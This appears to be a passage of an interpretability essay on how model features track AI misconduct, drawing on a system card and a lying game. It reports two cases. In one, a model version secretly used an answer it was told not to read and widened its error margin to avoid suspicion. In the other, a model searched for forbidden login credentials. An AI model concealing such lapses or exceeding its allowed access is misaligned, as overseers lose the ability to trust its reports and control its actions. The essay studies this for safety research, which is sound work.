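Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes features that were active during misconduct in real training and coding sessions, not just in games. Most of the evidence comes from early versions of the model, and Anthropic reports that the worst behaviour was rarer or absent in the final version.

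The researchers monitored features for concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and cheating on tasks. They flagged a session if a feature's highest activation was in the top 1% of a reference set. Many flagged sessions contained no misconduct, so the researchers used Claude to sort the sessions into groups and discarded groups in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction about it. Even with suitable features, they needed the context to tell whether the model was deceiving someone or only representing the concept of deception.

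In one session, the model had instructions not to read certain database records because they contained the answer to its task. It accidentally wrote a search that was too broad and saw the answer. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, but once the answer appeared, features for cheating and for having privileged information became strongly active. The model then submitted the answer without disclosing what had happened and widened its stated margin of error to make the result look less suspicious. Features for avoiding suspicion and strategic manipulation were active as it did so.

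In this case, the labels matched the model's behaviour much better than in the Secret Agenda game, and the timing of the activations distinguished an accident from a cover-up. But the researchers chose the session because of what the model did, so it can't show how often such features miss a cover-up. They also report only activations for this episode, without steering, so the features may have registered the concealment without helping to produce it.

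The researchers did use steering to study other kinds of misconduct. In one session, the model searched for login credentials it was not supposed to use, and a feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active during the search. Both suppressing and amplifying the feature made the search less common. With the feature suppressed, the model tried to do the task by ordinary means without considering the search, while amplifying it often led the model to call the task unsafe and refuse to continue.

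In some other settings, moderate amplification made misconduct more common, while stronger amplification led to refusals. Anthropic's explanation is that these features represent both an action and its wrongness, so moderate amplification makes the action more salient and stronger amplification also triggers refusal.

A simple invented model shows how this can happen. Suppose a feature with strength $x$ pushes the model towards an action by $2x$. It also activates a refusal feature, but only once $x$ is above 2, and the refusal feature then pushes back by $3(x-2)$:

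| strength | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| push towards the action | 0 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| push towards refusal | 0 | 0 | 6 | 18 |
| total | 0 | 4 | 2 | −2 |

The feature's connections stay the same, but its overall effect changes from encouraging the action to preventing it. A list of downstream features could show that both effects are possible, but predicting which is stronger would also require knowing the thresholds and the feature's usual strength. Testing a feature only at its highest and lowest settings, as in the published examples from the snail game, could miss an effect that occurs in between.

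Anthropic's researchers also compared versions of the model from different stages of its later training and found that the causal effects of individual features often changed. A feature that promotes concealment in one version might not do so in the next, so researchers would have to repeat the interventions on each new version.

### Clustering by connections alone

No published study seems to have grouped features by their connections alone and then found a group for deception. Lim and colleagues selected features by their labels and effects before examining the connections between them. In the desperation example, the researchers used connections to choose among features they had already found. The clusters that altered harmful medical advice in ADAG were formed from attribution profiles, but they consisted of neurons rather than features and did not concern deception.

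Such a group would be hard to find by comparing raw connection profiles, because its members would probably be analogues rather than substitutes. A lie about being a Snail and a lie about a stock trade involve different facts and words, so the features that produce them would tend to fall into separate clusters.

The Secret Agenda game could be a better starting point, because a researcher can change whether a statement is true without changing the statement. "I am a Snail" is a lie if the model is secretly a Slug and honest if it is a Snail. Researchers could build attribution graphs for both cases and look for features whose connections contribute to the sentence only when it is false. Some of these features would only represent the Slug role. To exclude them, researchers could repeat the comparison with lies about other subjects and group the features by how they connect to the true fact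 and the false statement. They could then test whether removing a group makes the model more honest on a subject that wasn't used to form the group.
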